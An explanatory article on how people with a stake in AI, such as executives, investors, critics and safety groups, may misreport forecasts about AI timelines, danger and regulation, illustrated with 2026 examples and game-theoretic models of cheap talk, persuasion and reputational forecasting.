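# Strategic misreporting of forecasts by interested parties in AI debates

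## What is strategic misreporting of a forecast, and who in AI might gain from it?

Strategic misreporting of a forecast means stating a forecast that differs from what one believes, to change what other people do. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because investors, legislators and workers must act now on guesses about what AI will do later. Many of the people best placed to make those guesses also gain or lose depending on how their audience acts.

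In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, spoke to the *Financial Times* about the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and others who work at a computer. He predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Microsoft operates Copilot, a widely used AI tool for office work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecast gives managers who believe it a reason to buy Copilot, and investors who believe it a reason to buy Microsoft shares.

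The evidence from that month mostly pointed the other way. Angelo (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* that lawyers and accountants were trying AI on narrow tasks such as document review, with marginal productivity gains, although one employment consultancy linked about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 to AI. Suleyman based his argument on the exponential growth of computing power. In June he explained that he had meant tasks, not whole jobs (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). In October he shared an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will replace only about 5% of human work over the next decade.

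The 5% is Acemoglu's forecast, not Suleyman's, so Suleyman's October post may be compatible with his February forecast. Mynavi News's *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) explains that Acemoglu thinks AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy, and that firms will actually automate about a quarter of those within ten years. Someone can forecast that AI will be able to do many tasks and still expect firms to automate far fewer. One line of the October post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026), is harder to reconcile with the February forecast: "Even 99% accuracy isn't enough for full automation". Suleyman may have been paraphrasing Acemoglu there too. The original deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to score the forecast.

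### Belief, report and stake

A forecaster's *belief* is the forecast they hold, and their *report* is the forecast they state. An *interested party* is a forecaster who gains or loses depending on what the audience does after hearing the forecast, and their *stake* is the size and direction of that gain or loss. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. In February, Suleyman's most visible stake favoured a short timeline.

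Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) formalizes the problem of a decision maker who asks for forecasts from experts who care which decision follows. These experts would like to supply forecasts that push the decision "in their favor". For example, an engineer whose firm will build a bridge if the traffic forecast is high enough has a reason to forecast high traffic as well as a reason to be accurate. Earlier schemes for paying experts by their accuracy had mostly assumed that experts had no stake in the decision.

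Beliefs are private, so clear examples of people reporting forecasts they don't believe are rare. One comes from CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform run by a Georgetown University centre. A question there asked whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law before late January 2025. A forecaster in the platform's top 1%, who had points but no money at stake, commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) uses him as its example of someone who has stopped reporting his true probabilities.

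The same incentive seems to affect large numbers of forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) used data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found that predictions were substantially inflated when the event could occur early. The data record what forecasters reported, not what they believed, so their impatience for a score is an inference from the pattern, and the study recommends a controlled experiment. Still, questions about when AI will reach some milestone are usually of this kind, because they can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline.

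### Other ways for a forecast to mislead

If Suleyman's forecast fails, that won't show that he misreported, because he may have believed it. *Will AI really kill most desk jobs* (2026), a *Financial Times* column reprinted under that title in The Irish Times, attributes such forecasts to honest error. It argues that technology leaders underrate what other people's jobs involve. Lawyers go to court, project managers visit sites, and a study of Norwegian workers found that meetings took up 12% of working hours. The columnist thinks nearly everyone makes this mistake, and that this is why people say in surveys that AI will replace many jobs but not their own.

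People with a *motivated belief* also report what they believe, but what they would like to be true has influenced that belief. An executive whose career and fortune depend on AI arriving early may come to expect that it will. Selection can produce much the same result without changing anyone's beliefs. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggests in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. Company forecasts would then tend to be early even if every employee were candid.

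A speaker can also mislead by disclosing true facts selectively. Angelo mentions a study by the research nonprofit METR in which software developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI. Someone arguing for rapid automation could cite the growth of computing power and leave out this study. Someone arguing the opposite could cite the study and leave out that it tested tools from early 2025.

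Misreporting is harder to detect when a forecast is vague, because there is no definite claim to check. The *Financial Times* columnist could not tell whether Suleyman meant that AI would have taken over the work in 18 months or would only be capable of doing so. The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, is also vague, since companies define it differently. Axios, in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, adds that "a few years" is a convenient distance for AGI because it is near enough to tantalise people but far enough off that most will have forgotten the promise. A speaker who defines a term loosely can adopt its weaker meaning when the date arrives. It is doubtful that Suleyman's June explanation was a retreat of this sort, because he had said "tasks" in February, and the headline over Angelo's article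 turned this into "all white-collar work".

### Calibration and directional bias

Some of this confusion goes away when forecasters give numbers. A forecaster might give a new model a 70% chance of passing a certain test by December. If the model doesn't pass, that alone does not refute the forecast, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. Over many forecasts, though, anyone can check whether the forecaster is well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

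*Directional bias* is a tendency to err more often, or further, on one side of the outcome than on the other. A good calibration record can hide it. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, 50 that would please its investors (such as a launch on schedule) and 50 that would worry them (such as a security breach). If 30 of the welcome events and 40 of the unwelcome ones happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, because 70 of the 100 events happened. But the welcome events happened 60% of the time and the unwelcome ones 80%, so the company overstated the chance of good news by ten percentage points and understated the chance of bad news by the same amount.

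Strategic misreporting would produce a bias like that, in the speaker's favour, but so would motivated belief and selection. A score can therefore establish the bias but not the motive. There are hardly any scores for forecasts on the largest AI questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AGI forecasting lacks resolved predictions against which anyone could check calibration. Suleyman gave no probability, but his forecast will supply one data point by August 2027, provided people can agree on what "fully automated" meant.

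### Who gains from which forecast

The table below lists how each group could gain if its audience believed a given forecast. These are possible motives inferred from each group's position, not evidence that anyone has acted on them.

| Group | Timelines | Danger from AI | Cost of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Short: attracts capital, staff and customers. Long: makes new rules look less urgent. | High: advertises a powerful product; supports rules that small rivals cannot meet. Low: reassures customers and regulators. | High: an argument against a rule. Low: useful if the firm already complies and rivals do not. |
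| Chip makers | Short: customers order hardware now. Long: weakens the case for export controls. | Low: weakens the case for pauses and export controls. High: may sell hardware for defence. | High: an argument against limits on sales or data centres. Low: useful if a rule would steer buyers to their chips. |
| Investors | Short: raises the price of AI shares they hold. Long: lowers the price of shares they want to buy. | Low: protects AI holdings. High: helps holdings in security and testing firms. | High: wards off rules on their holdings. Low: helps if rules would protect those holdings from competition. |
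| Safety organisations | Short: makes their work urgent to donors and legislators. Long: makes slow research look worth funding. | High: brings money and attention. Low: lets them claim that their methods work. | Low: makes the rules they propose easier to pass. High: may favour voluntary schemes that they run. |
| Academic critics | Long: supports rival research programmes. Short: helps win grants for work on AI's effects. | Low for future catastrophe: draws attention to present harms. High: helps those who study catastrophe. | Low: supports rules they advocate. High: may please industry funders. |
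| Commentators | Short: dramatic news. Long: appeals to a sceptical readership. | High: alarm draws readers. Low: so does debunking alarm. | High or low, as their readers prefer. |
| Governments | Short: justifies spending and a race with rivals. Long: excuses delay. | High: justifies new powers. Low: protects growth and domestic firms. | High: defends a decision not to regulate. Low: defends a rule already passed. |

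Reactions to AI companies' warnings in the autumn of 2026 fit several rows. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", that President Trump called them "a hoax", and that Chinese state media attributed an Anthropic announcement to competition from China. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, in a reply to Suleyman quoted by Asianet Newsable, called AI doomerism "the mirror image of the positive hyperbole" and asked for less of both. An investor still waiting to buy would want people to hear roughly that message, though Gurley may also be right.

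Critics of the companies also belong in the table. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their talk of danger leaves the public dependent on them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), argues in *Promises are cheap* that technology executives lose nothing by making bold predictions and that editors like them because they bring clicks. Both may be right, but Kersting's university competes with companies for researchers and attention, and Marcus writes a newsletter whose readers come for scepticism.

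### One speaker, several audiences

Most rows have entries on both sides, and a single company can have both incentives in the same document. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent the autumn preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), it wanted a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its previous funding round, and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. Investors will pay for that only if they expect AI to do a great deal fairly soon. But regulators also read prospectuses, and securities law penalises a company that conceals a material risk from investors.

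The version of Anthropic's IPO document that reached reporters in September devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks, including "existential risks to humanity", and 48 to the business. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, notes that the document also promised that AI could "transform every sector of the global economy". The warnings could also put investors off. One investment analyst told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had every reason to question whether a company with misbehaving models could keep growing.

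Readers of the public version, released in late October, disagreed about which pull had won. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the effort to warn investors remarkable. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, concluded in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Kersting's theory implies that AI companies overstate danger for gain, while Mowshowitz's reading implies that Anthropic understated it for gain, so knowing that a company has a stake is not enough to tell a listener which way to correct.

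Microsoft has similarly conflicting incentives. A short timeline helps to sell Copilot, but it also creates a political risk, because frightened workers vote. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that Suleyman called public worry about jobs "overblown" in an October post.

### Why an interest does not make a forecast false

Many people treat a forecaster's interest as a refutation of the forecast. The summary of *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, says that the death of humanity is not coming and continues: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Taken as an argument, this is a circumstantial *ad hominem* fallacy. Whether AI will kill people depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them, not on who profits from the forecast. Similarly, a roofer who would earn money by fixing a leak may well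 be right that the roof is leaking.

Somebody gains from short timelines and somebody gains from long ones, so a listener who consistently rejected forecasts because somebody gains from them would have to reject both. The same listener would have to reject Messer's own forecast, "the most magical age in human history", once he had anything to sell. Some people who warn of danger also have stakes quite unlike a company's. Barfield names the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

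An expert's stake in a forecast affects how much it should change a listener's confidence. Suppose the listener is initially 20% confident that AI will manage some task by a deadline. A disinterested expert says "it will" in 80% of the cases where that is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. Out of 100 cases, the expert would say it in 16 of the 20 true ones and 16 of the 80 false ones, so hearing it should raise the listener's confidence to 50%. An interested expert says it in 95% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. That gives 19 true assertions and 64 false ones, so the listener's confidence should rise only to about 23%. If an expert would say it whatever the facts, the listener should stay at 20%.

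Even that last expert's forecast doesn't push a listener's confidence below 20%. It would do so only if the expert were more likely to say "it will" when that is false than when it is true, and wanting to sell software gives no reason for that. Suleyman's February sentence should probably move a listener only slightly, since the head of Microsoft's AI division might well have said something similar whether or not automation was close. But he also cited the growth in computing power, which a listener can check without trusting him.

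## How much can a listener learn from a forecaster with a known interest?

An expert who predicts an event in 80% of the cases where it won't happen still gives listeners a little information, but nothing keeps that rate fixed. If listeners start to discount the expert's forecasts, the expert can exaggerate more, which gives listeners a reason to discount them further. Game theorists have worked out where this process can settle.

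Most work on this question starts from the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The model concerns *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send, bind no one and give the listener no way to check them at the time. Most public forecasts about AI are close to cheap talk.

### Why exact truth-telling breaks down

Suppose an executive at an AI company (the sender) knows how soon AI will be able to do some kind of work, represented by a number t between 0 (late) and 1 (soon). A legislator (the receiver) doesn't know t and thinks every value equally likely. She sends him a message, and he then chooses how much to prepare, represented by a number a between 0 and 1.

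The listener wants his preparation, a, to match the truth, t, so he loses (a − t)². The forecaster wants him to prepare slightly more than that, by an amount b that both of them know, so she loses (a − t − b)². Sobel (2007) uses this version as the leading example in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, and points out that the message appears in neither person's payoff. The forecaster therefore cares about her message only because it affects what the listener does.

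Suppose b is 0.1 and the listener believes any number the forecaster gives him. If she knows that t is 0.4, she says 0.5, and he does exactly what she wants. She would also add 0.1 at nearly every other value of t, so he learns to subtract 0.1. She then says 0.6 when t is 0.4. Whatever correction he settles on, she can add enough to cancel it. Exact reporting can't last, because she would always rather he believed that t was 0.1 higher than it is.

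Vague forecasts can remain credible. If a forecaster can say only "late" or "soon", and "soon" would make the listener prepare far more than she wants, she may prefer to say "late" when that is true.

### The worked case

Say the two messages are "below x" and "above x". After "below x" the legislator's best action is the midpoint of that range, x/2, and after "above x" it is (1 + x)/2. An executive whose t is exactly x must be indifferent between the messages, since otherwise people just to one side of x would switch. She wants x + 0.1, so x + 0.1 has to lie halfway between his two actions:

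x + 0.1 = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The listener therefore acts on 0.15 or 0.65. At t = 0.3, the forecaster wants him to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. At t = 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she truthfully says "below 0.3".

With more than two messages, the same condition makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width w, the widths of N intervals add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.1, the expression is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so two is the limit. The limit is three messages for b = 0.05 and seven for b = 0.01. If b is 0.25 or more, she can't send even two distinct messages, so she conveys nothing.

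Before hearing anything, the legislator faces a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. With two possible messages, the average remaining variance is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. One vague message from a speaker with a known and fairly large bias therefore removes, on average, 63% of the legislator's uncertainty, as measured by variance. The less welcome message, "below 0.3", is more informative because it covers a narrow range, while "above 0.3" covers most of the scale.

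The vagueness also hurts the executive. Her expected loss is the listener's remaining variance plus b², or about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to telling the exact truth. She would therefore be better off on average if she were unable to exaggerate, which gives both honest and dishonest companies a reason to make their claims checkable.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

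### Babbling

The 0.031 is the best he can do in this model, and he may do worse. If the legislator ignores everything the executive says, she has no reason to make her words informative, and if they are uninformative, he is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and one exists for every value of b. Under the worked case's conditions, both people expect to do best in the most informative equilibrium. But a public that believes AI companies will say anything could be stuck in a babbling equilibrium even when the companies' interests are close enough to its own for some informative communication.

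A small b also allows an informative forecast only if the executive wants more preparation when t is higher, as the model assumes. Sobel's slides give the necessary condition that senders who know different things must want different actions. A company that wants customers to spend as much as possible, whatever AI can do, has the same preference at every t, so its cheap talk conveys nothing. If Microsoft would lose much if customers bought Copilot because of Suleyman's 18-month forecast and then cancelled in disappointment, the forecast may contain some information.

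The model also reduces the listener's problem to one number on one scale. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study advice when there are many possible actions and much is unknown. They find an equilibrium in which the outcome is the one the sender would have chosen with full authority to decide. A legislator can correct a number by subtracting 0.1, but correcting a recommendation to adopt one of forty unfamiliar policies is much harder. Much of the advice that governments get about AI consists of recommendations like this.

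### When the listener doesn't know the bias

The assumption that the legislator knows b exactly is a strong one. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, model investors who are unsure whether an analyst's interests match theirs. Even slight uncertainty prevents the analyst from fully revealing what they know, even if they are unbiased. Equilibria then arise in which analysts use coarse categories, like brokers' ratings. Under certain conditions an unbiased analyst can credibly convey bad news, but never good news.

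Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all experts are candid and the other half are promoters who say "soon" whatever they know. Suppose also that "soon" is true in 50 cases out of 100. Listeners will hear "soon" in all 50 of those cases and in 25 of the others, so "soon" will be right only two times in three. They will hear "late" in the remaining 25 cases, and it will always be right. When a candid expert knows that the answer is "soon" and says so, listeners can't tell her from a promoter, because a promoter could say anything she says.

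Blanes i Vidal (2003) derived a related prediction and found support for it in a large database of earnings forecasts. Investors reacted more to bad news than to good, and the difference was larger where they had more reason to suspect the analyst.

A forecast about AI timelines should be more persuasive when it goes against the bias listeners suspect in the speaker, such as a late date from a suspected promoter or an early date from a suspected habitual sceptic. This helps less with claims about danger, because listeners often can't tell which way a speaker such as Anthropic is likely to lean. When they can't, neither a warning nor a reassurance gains this extra credibility.

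Some kinds of doubt can improve communication. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that a receiver sometimes does better when unsure whether the sender knows anything. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) finds that a small chance of garbling the message helps at almost every level of bias. It recounts an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not. These results are hard to apply to public forecasts because the benefit depends on everyone knowing how likely it is that the sender is uninformed or that the message is lost or garbled.

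### When lying has a price

In pure cheap talk, words have no fixed meaning. The sender could use the names of football teams as messages, as Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides for a game theory course. The model therefore can't explain exaggeration, which requires words whose accepted meaning goes beyond what the speaker believes.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives messages a literal meaning and makes it costly to depart from it. The cost might be a penalty after an audit, the effort of falsifying the accounts, damage to a reputation or a dislike of lying. Suppose that overstating t by x costs the executive kx², where k measures how much lying hurts her. If the scale had no upper end, there would be an equilibrium in which she always overstated by b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, she would say 0.5 when t is 0.4, and the legislator would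 subtract 0.1 and learn t exactly.

The forecaster's lie harms her and fools no one, but she can't stop, because if she said 0.4, the listener would subtract 0.1 as usual and act on 0.3. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) makes the more general point that lies need not deceive and that people can deceive without lying. Likewise, a company could strategically misreport its forecasts while an experienced audience draws roughly correct conclusions from them.

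Real scales have endpoints, and Kartik shows that senders with low values then still reveal themselves through inflated messages, while those with high values can't exaggerate enough to stand apart and cluster on the highest claims. An AI timeline, for example, can't be sooner than "now". When a promoter of AI says "ten years", a listener may be able to subtract the usual exaggeration and roughly estimate what the promoter believes. "Within a year or so" is nearer the end of the scale, where confident and merely hopeful promoters sound alike. More senders cluster there when they are less deterred from lying, and reports approach the truth as the deterrent becomes very strong.

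### When some listeners believe everything

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study a similar model in which some receivers are credulous. Their credulity works like a cost of lying, because a speaker who exaggerates too much shifts their beliefs further than she wants.

In the quadratic case with no upper limit on the scale, a forecaster who wants the average action to be b above the truth overstates by b/q, where q is the share of the audience that takes her literally. If b = 0.1 and a quarter of the audience takes her literally, she overstates by 0.4. The other three quarters know this, subtract 0.4 and learn the truth. The credulous quarter act on a number that is 0.4 too high, so the average action is 0.1 above the truth.

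The formula implies that the fewer credulous listeners there are, the more the forecaster exaggerates and the more she misleads each of them. A forecast that professional investors discount correctly could therefore still badly mislead a student choosing a career or a small investor choosing a share. Saying that "everyone knows" executives exaggerate is a defence of the exaggeration only if everyone really does know.

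### When the speaker can withhold facts but not invent them

So far the executive could say anything. Another line of work, which Kartik traces to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, assumes that a speaker can stay silent but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses.

Suppose companies have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, each can publish its score or stay silent, and customers at first assume a silent company has the average score of 50. Every company above 50 then publishes. The silent companies now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this repeats until only companies with scores near zero stay silent. Customers therefore learn nearly every company's score, even though every company is trying to look good.

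How much a listener can learn depends on what the speaker can prove. Sobel's slides show that if a sender wants her value to seem high and can prove that it is at least as high as it really is, full disclosure is the only outcome. If she can prove only that it is no higher, this creates no new equilibria. Companies that promote short timelines can often supply the first kind of proof by demonstrating what a model can already do. If such a company doesn't disclose its results on a well-known test, customers should assume that the results were poor.

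Listeners can treat a company's silence as a sign of bad results only if they know it has results, since it may simply not have run the test. They also cannot verify a forecast when it is made, only the facts behind it. In Suleyman's case, those facts go beyond the growth in computing power that he cited. Microsoft can presumably measure how much work its customers get done with Copilot, and a customer weighing his forecast could reasonably ask for those figures.

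### When the speaker chooses the test in advance

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced a model called *Bayesian persuasion* in 2011. In it, a sender who doesn't yet know the answer designs a test, tells the receiver how it works and commits to publishing the result whatever it is. Even with this commitment, she can influence what the receiver concludes by choosing which test to run.

Suppose an AI system is ready for some job in 30 cases out of 100, and a customer will buy if the chance that it is ready is at least 50%. The customer never buys without a test and buys 30 times with a perfect one. But the company can choose a lenient test that all 30 ready systems and 30 of the 70 unready ones pass. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being ready, so the customer buys 60 times.

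Nobody has lied, and the customer understands the test perfectly, but the test doesn't improve the customer's decisions. Without it, the customer would be right in 70 cases out of 100 by never buying. With the lenient test, the customer is right in the 30 cases where a ready system passes and the 40 where an unready one fails, which is also 70. A customer who insists on a 75% chance that a passing system is ready does better, because the company then has to pick a test that only 10 of the 70 unready systems pass.

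An AI company that announces in advance which benchmark it will use to show that its system can do a job is in roughly this position. Customers might learn little about whether the system can do the job from the company's forecast that it will pass, even if that forecast is sincere and well calibrated. If the company can also drop the benchmark after a bad result, it hasn't made the commitment the model assumes, and customers should trust a pass even less.

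### When two speakers have opposed interests

Listeners to the AI debate usually hear from more than one side. Suppose the executive with b = 0.1 is joined by a critic who is equally well informed but wants 0.1 less preparation than the truth calls for, and the two report at the same time. In one equilibrium, the executive says whether t is above or below 0.2, and the critic says whether it is above or below 0.8. The legislator combines the reports and acts on 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At t = 0.2 the executive wants 0.3, which is equally far from 0.1 and 0.5, so the executive gains nothing by misreporting on either side of the cutoff. By symmetry, the same is true of the critic at 0.8. The variance left in the legislator's estimate of t falls from 0.031 with the executive alone to 0.019 with both.

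The listener can learn more if there are two questions. If the executive is biased only about timing and the critic only about danger, he can learn both answers exactly by asking the executive about danger and the critic about timing. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a construction of this kind by the economist Marco Battaglini and found that laboratory subjects extracted more information from two speakers than from one. The method fails if the two speakers are directly opposed on everything. It is also hard to apply to AI, where most groups have some stake in timelines, danger and the cost of regulation.

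Competition between senders can also make communication worse. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports another experiment, in which two senders had preferences that the receiver couldn't see. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Public debate about AI looks more like this experiment than like the two-question case, because audiences often have to guess what each speaker wants.

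### What people do in the laboratory

The basic model is hard to test with field data because nobody can observe what a forecaster privately knows. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested it on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message about it, and the receiver then picked an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the number, and senders earned most when it was higher than the number by an amount d. Both players knew d. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

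The table compares the correlations Cai and Wang measured with those in the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between number and message means the messages reveal the number completely, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it.

| Gap d | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | Number and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
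| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

All three correlations fell as the gap widened, consistent with the central prediction. But when interests diverged by more than a little, senders revealed more and receivers trusted them more than they should have. At a gap of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, messages were inflated but still informative. When senders said 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases.

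At a gap of 4, receivers lost points by trusting the messages. They averaged 65.8, but would have averaged about 71.6 if they had ignored every message and chosen 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, against a predicted 29.5. The messages contained useful information, but receivers as a group did not benefit from it because they corrected too little for the exaggeration.

Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the subjects into types. Some senders always told the truth, and others named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed whatever they heard, and others subtracted the gap. A model in which people understand each other but make random mistakes also fitted the data well, so the experiment doesn't settle why people overcommunicate. Subjects showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese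 subjects. In an experiment on biased recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh also found that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying, and that decision makers only partly discounted experts' recommendations.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI executives. The students played for sums that averaged between about $10 and $32 a session, and their aversion to lying might not hold when the stake is a share offering. Laboratory messages are also simpler than speeches. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) points out that most of these experiments let senders transmit little more than the hidden number, whereas an executive can choose a word like "automated" and leave the audience to decide what it means. The receivers' failure to correct enough for the sender's bias seems more likely to carry over, because they made this mistake even though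 they knew the exact size of the bias and saw the true number after every round.

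## Does caring about a reputation for accuracy keep forecasters honest?

Unlike the senders in Cai and Wang's experiment, who gained when receivers chose a high action, many forecasters don't mind what people do with a forecast. But they want to be thought good at forecasting, because that affects who hires, quotes or promotes them, and this can also distort what they report. Forecasters who want to look well informed may move their forecasts towards what everyone else thinks, and those who want to be the single best forecaster may move theirs away from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, quote two economists who argued that analysts' published numbers "accurately measure the analysts' expectations" because their livelihoods depend on accuracy. That doesn't follow, since analysts can have both of these reasons to misreport.

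### Shading towards the consensus

Suppose the public evidence puts some AI capability 10 years away (the consensus), while a forecaster's own research points to 4 years (her private signal). If the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 7 years.

Her audience will eventually see the true date and use it to judge how good her research was. If the audience assumes her forecasts are honest, it can infer from a report of 7 that her private signal was 4. But she doesn't expect 4 to look good, since she thinks the answer is around 7. She would rather have the audience think her research pointed to 7, which it will if she reports 8.5, halfway between 7 and 10. Economists call this shading *herding*, although she isn't copying any particular person.

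Shading her forecast helps the forecaster only because the audience tries to separate her research from what she could have read in a newspaper. If the audience committed to scoring her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best to say 7. But an audience deciding whom to consult next has good reason to ask what she knew that others didn't.

The trick also stops working once the audience expects it. The audience then reads 8.5 as a signal of 4 again, and she has to say 9.25 to get credit for a signal of 7. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, only a vague forecast can stay credible. If she can say only "sooner than 10" or "later than 10", a signal of 4 makes "sooner" more likely to be right, so she truthfully says that.

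Because the forecaster wants to seem good at her job, she gives the audience much less information than she could. If the consensus has a standard deviation of 3 years, hearing "sooner" moves the audience's estimate to about 8.3 years, whether her signal was 4 or 9. On average, the one-word message removes about 32% of the variance in the audience's estimate, while an honest number would have removed half.

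In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody disagrees about what the listener should do. The paper shows that complete honesty still fails in all but special cases. One exception is a yes-or-no question on which the public is unsure. If an expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, she can report it honestly as long as the public puts the chance of "yes" between 30% and 70%. If the public puts it at 80% and her evidence points to "no", the chance of "yes" is still 63%, so she says "yes" and doesn't reveal her evidence.

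This assumes that the expert knows no more about her talent than her audience does. Better-informed people tend to hold views further from the consensus, so an expert who knows she is good may want to sound more extreme than she is. Caring about her reputation can therefore also lead her to exaggerate.

### Exaggerating to win

In a forecasting contest, whoever makes the closest forecast wins the prize, and those who tie share it. The prize may be just publicity, such as the write-up the *Wall Street Journal* typically gave the winner of its half-yearly survey.

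In a very large field, a forecaster wins only by being almost exactly right, and she shares the prize with every rival who is right too. A forecast of 7 years gives her the best chance of being right, and moving it slightly towards 4 hardly lowers that chance. But she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won, because their forecasts also give weight to the consensus of 10. If all her rivals were honest, her best entry would be 4, which gives the consensus no weight.

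Her rivals can reason in the same way, and as they spread out she has less to gain from moving away. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out where this settles. If τ is the precision of private signals and ν the precision of the public evidence (precision being one divided by the variance), the equilibrium weight on the private signal is

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

With τ and ν equal, the weight is 0.618 instead of the honest 0.5, and her forecast is about 6.3 years. Unlike shading, this exaggeration persists even when everyone expects it, because the forecast itself determines who wins. A listener who knows the rule can work back from 6.3 to her signal of 4, and then to the honest forecast of 7 years.

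The contest can make the forecasters' average more accurate even though it makes each forecaster less accurate. Suppose the true answer is 6 years and many forecasters' signals scatter around it. Their honest forecasts would average 8 years, because everyone gives half the weight to the same mistaken consensus of 10 years. Their contest entries would average about 7.5 years.

Forecasters may publish different forecasts even when they all believe the same thing. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information. Some of their clients follow forecasters' records closely, while occasional clients choose whoever did best last time. The published forecasts then resemble the probability distribution that all the forecasters privately accept. If they all think there is a 20% chance of growth below 1%, about a fifth of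 them will forecast growth below 1%. A wide range of published AI timelines is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters disagree.

### What economists' forecasts show

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) combine the two motives in one model. Forecasts in the model are honest only when the two motives exactly cancel out. To find out which motive was stronger in practice, they used 1,318 forecasts of annual US output growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004.

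Marinovic and colleagues could not observe the forecasters' private information, so they inferred how much weight forecasters gave it from how much growth and the forecasts each varied and how closely the two moved together. The weight was about 0.27, whereas an honest Bayesian (someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability) would have used 0.13. If the public evidence pointed to 3% growth and a forecaster's own analysis to 7%, the honest forecast would be about 3.5% and the typical published one about 4.1%. The estimate was compatible with forecasters who cared only about winning.

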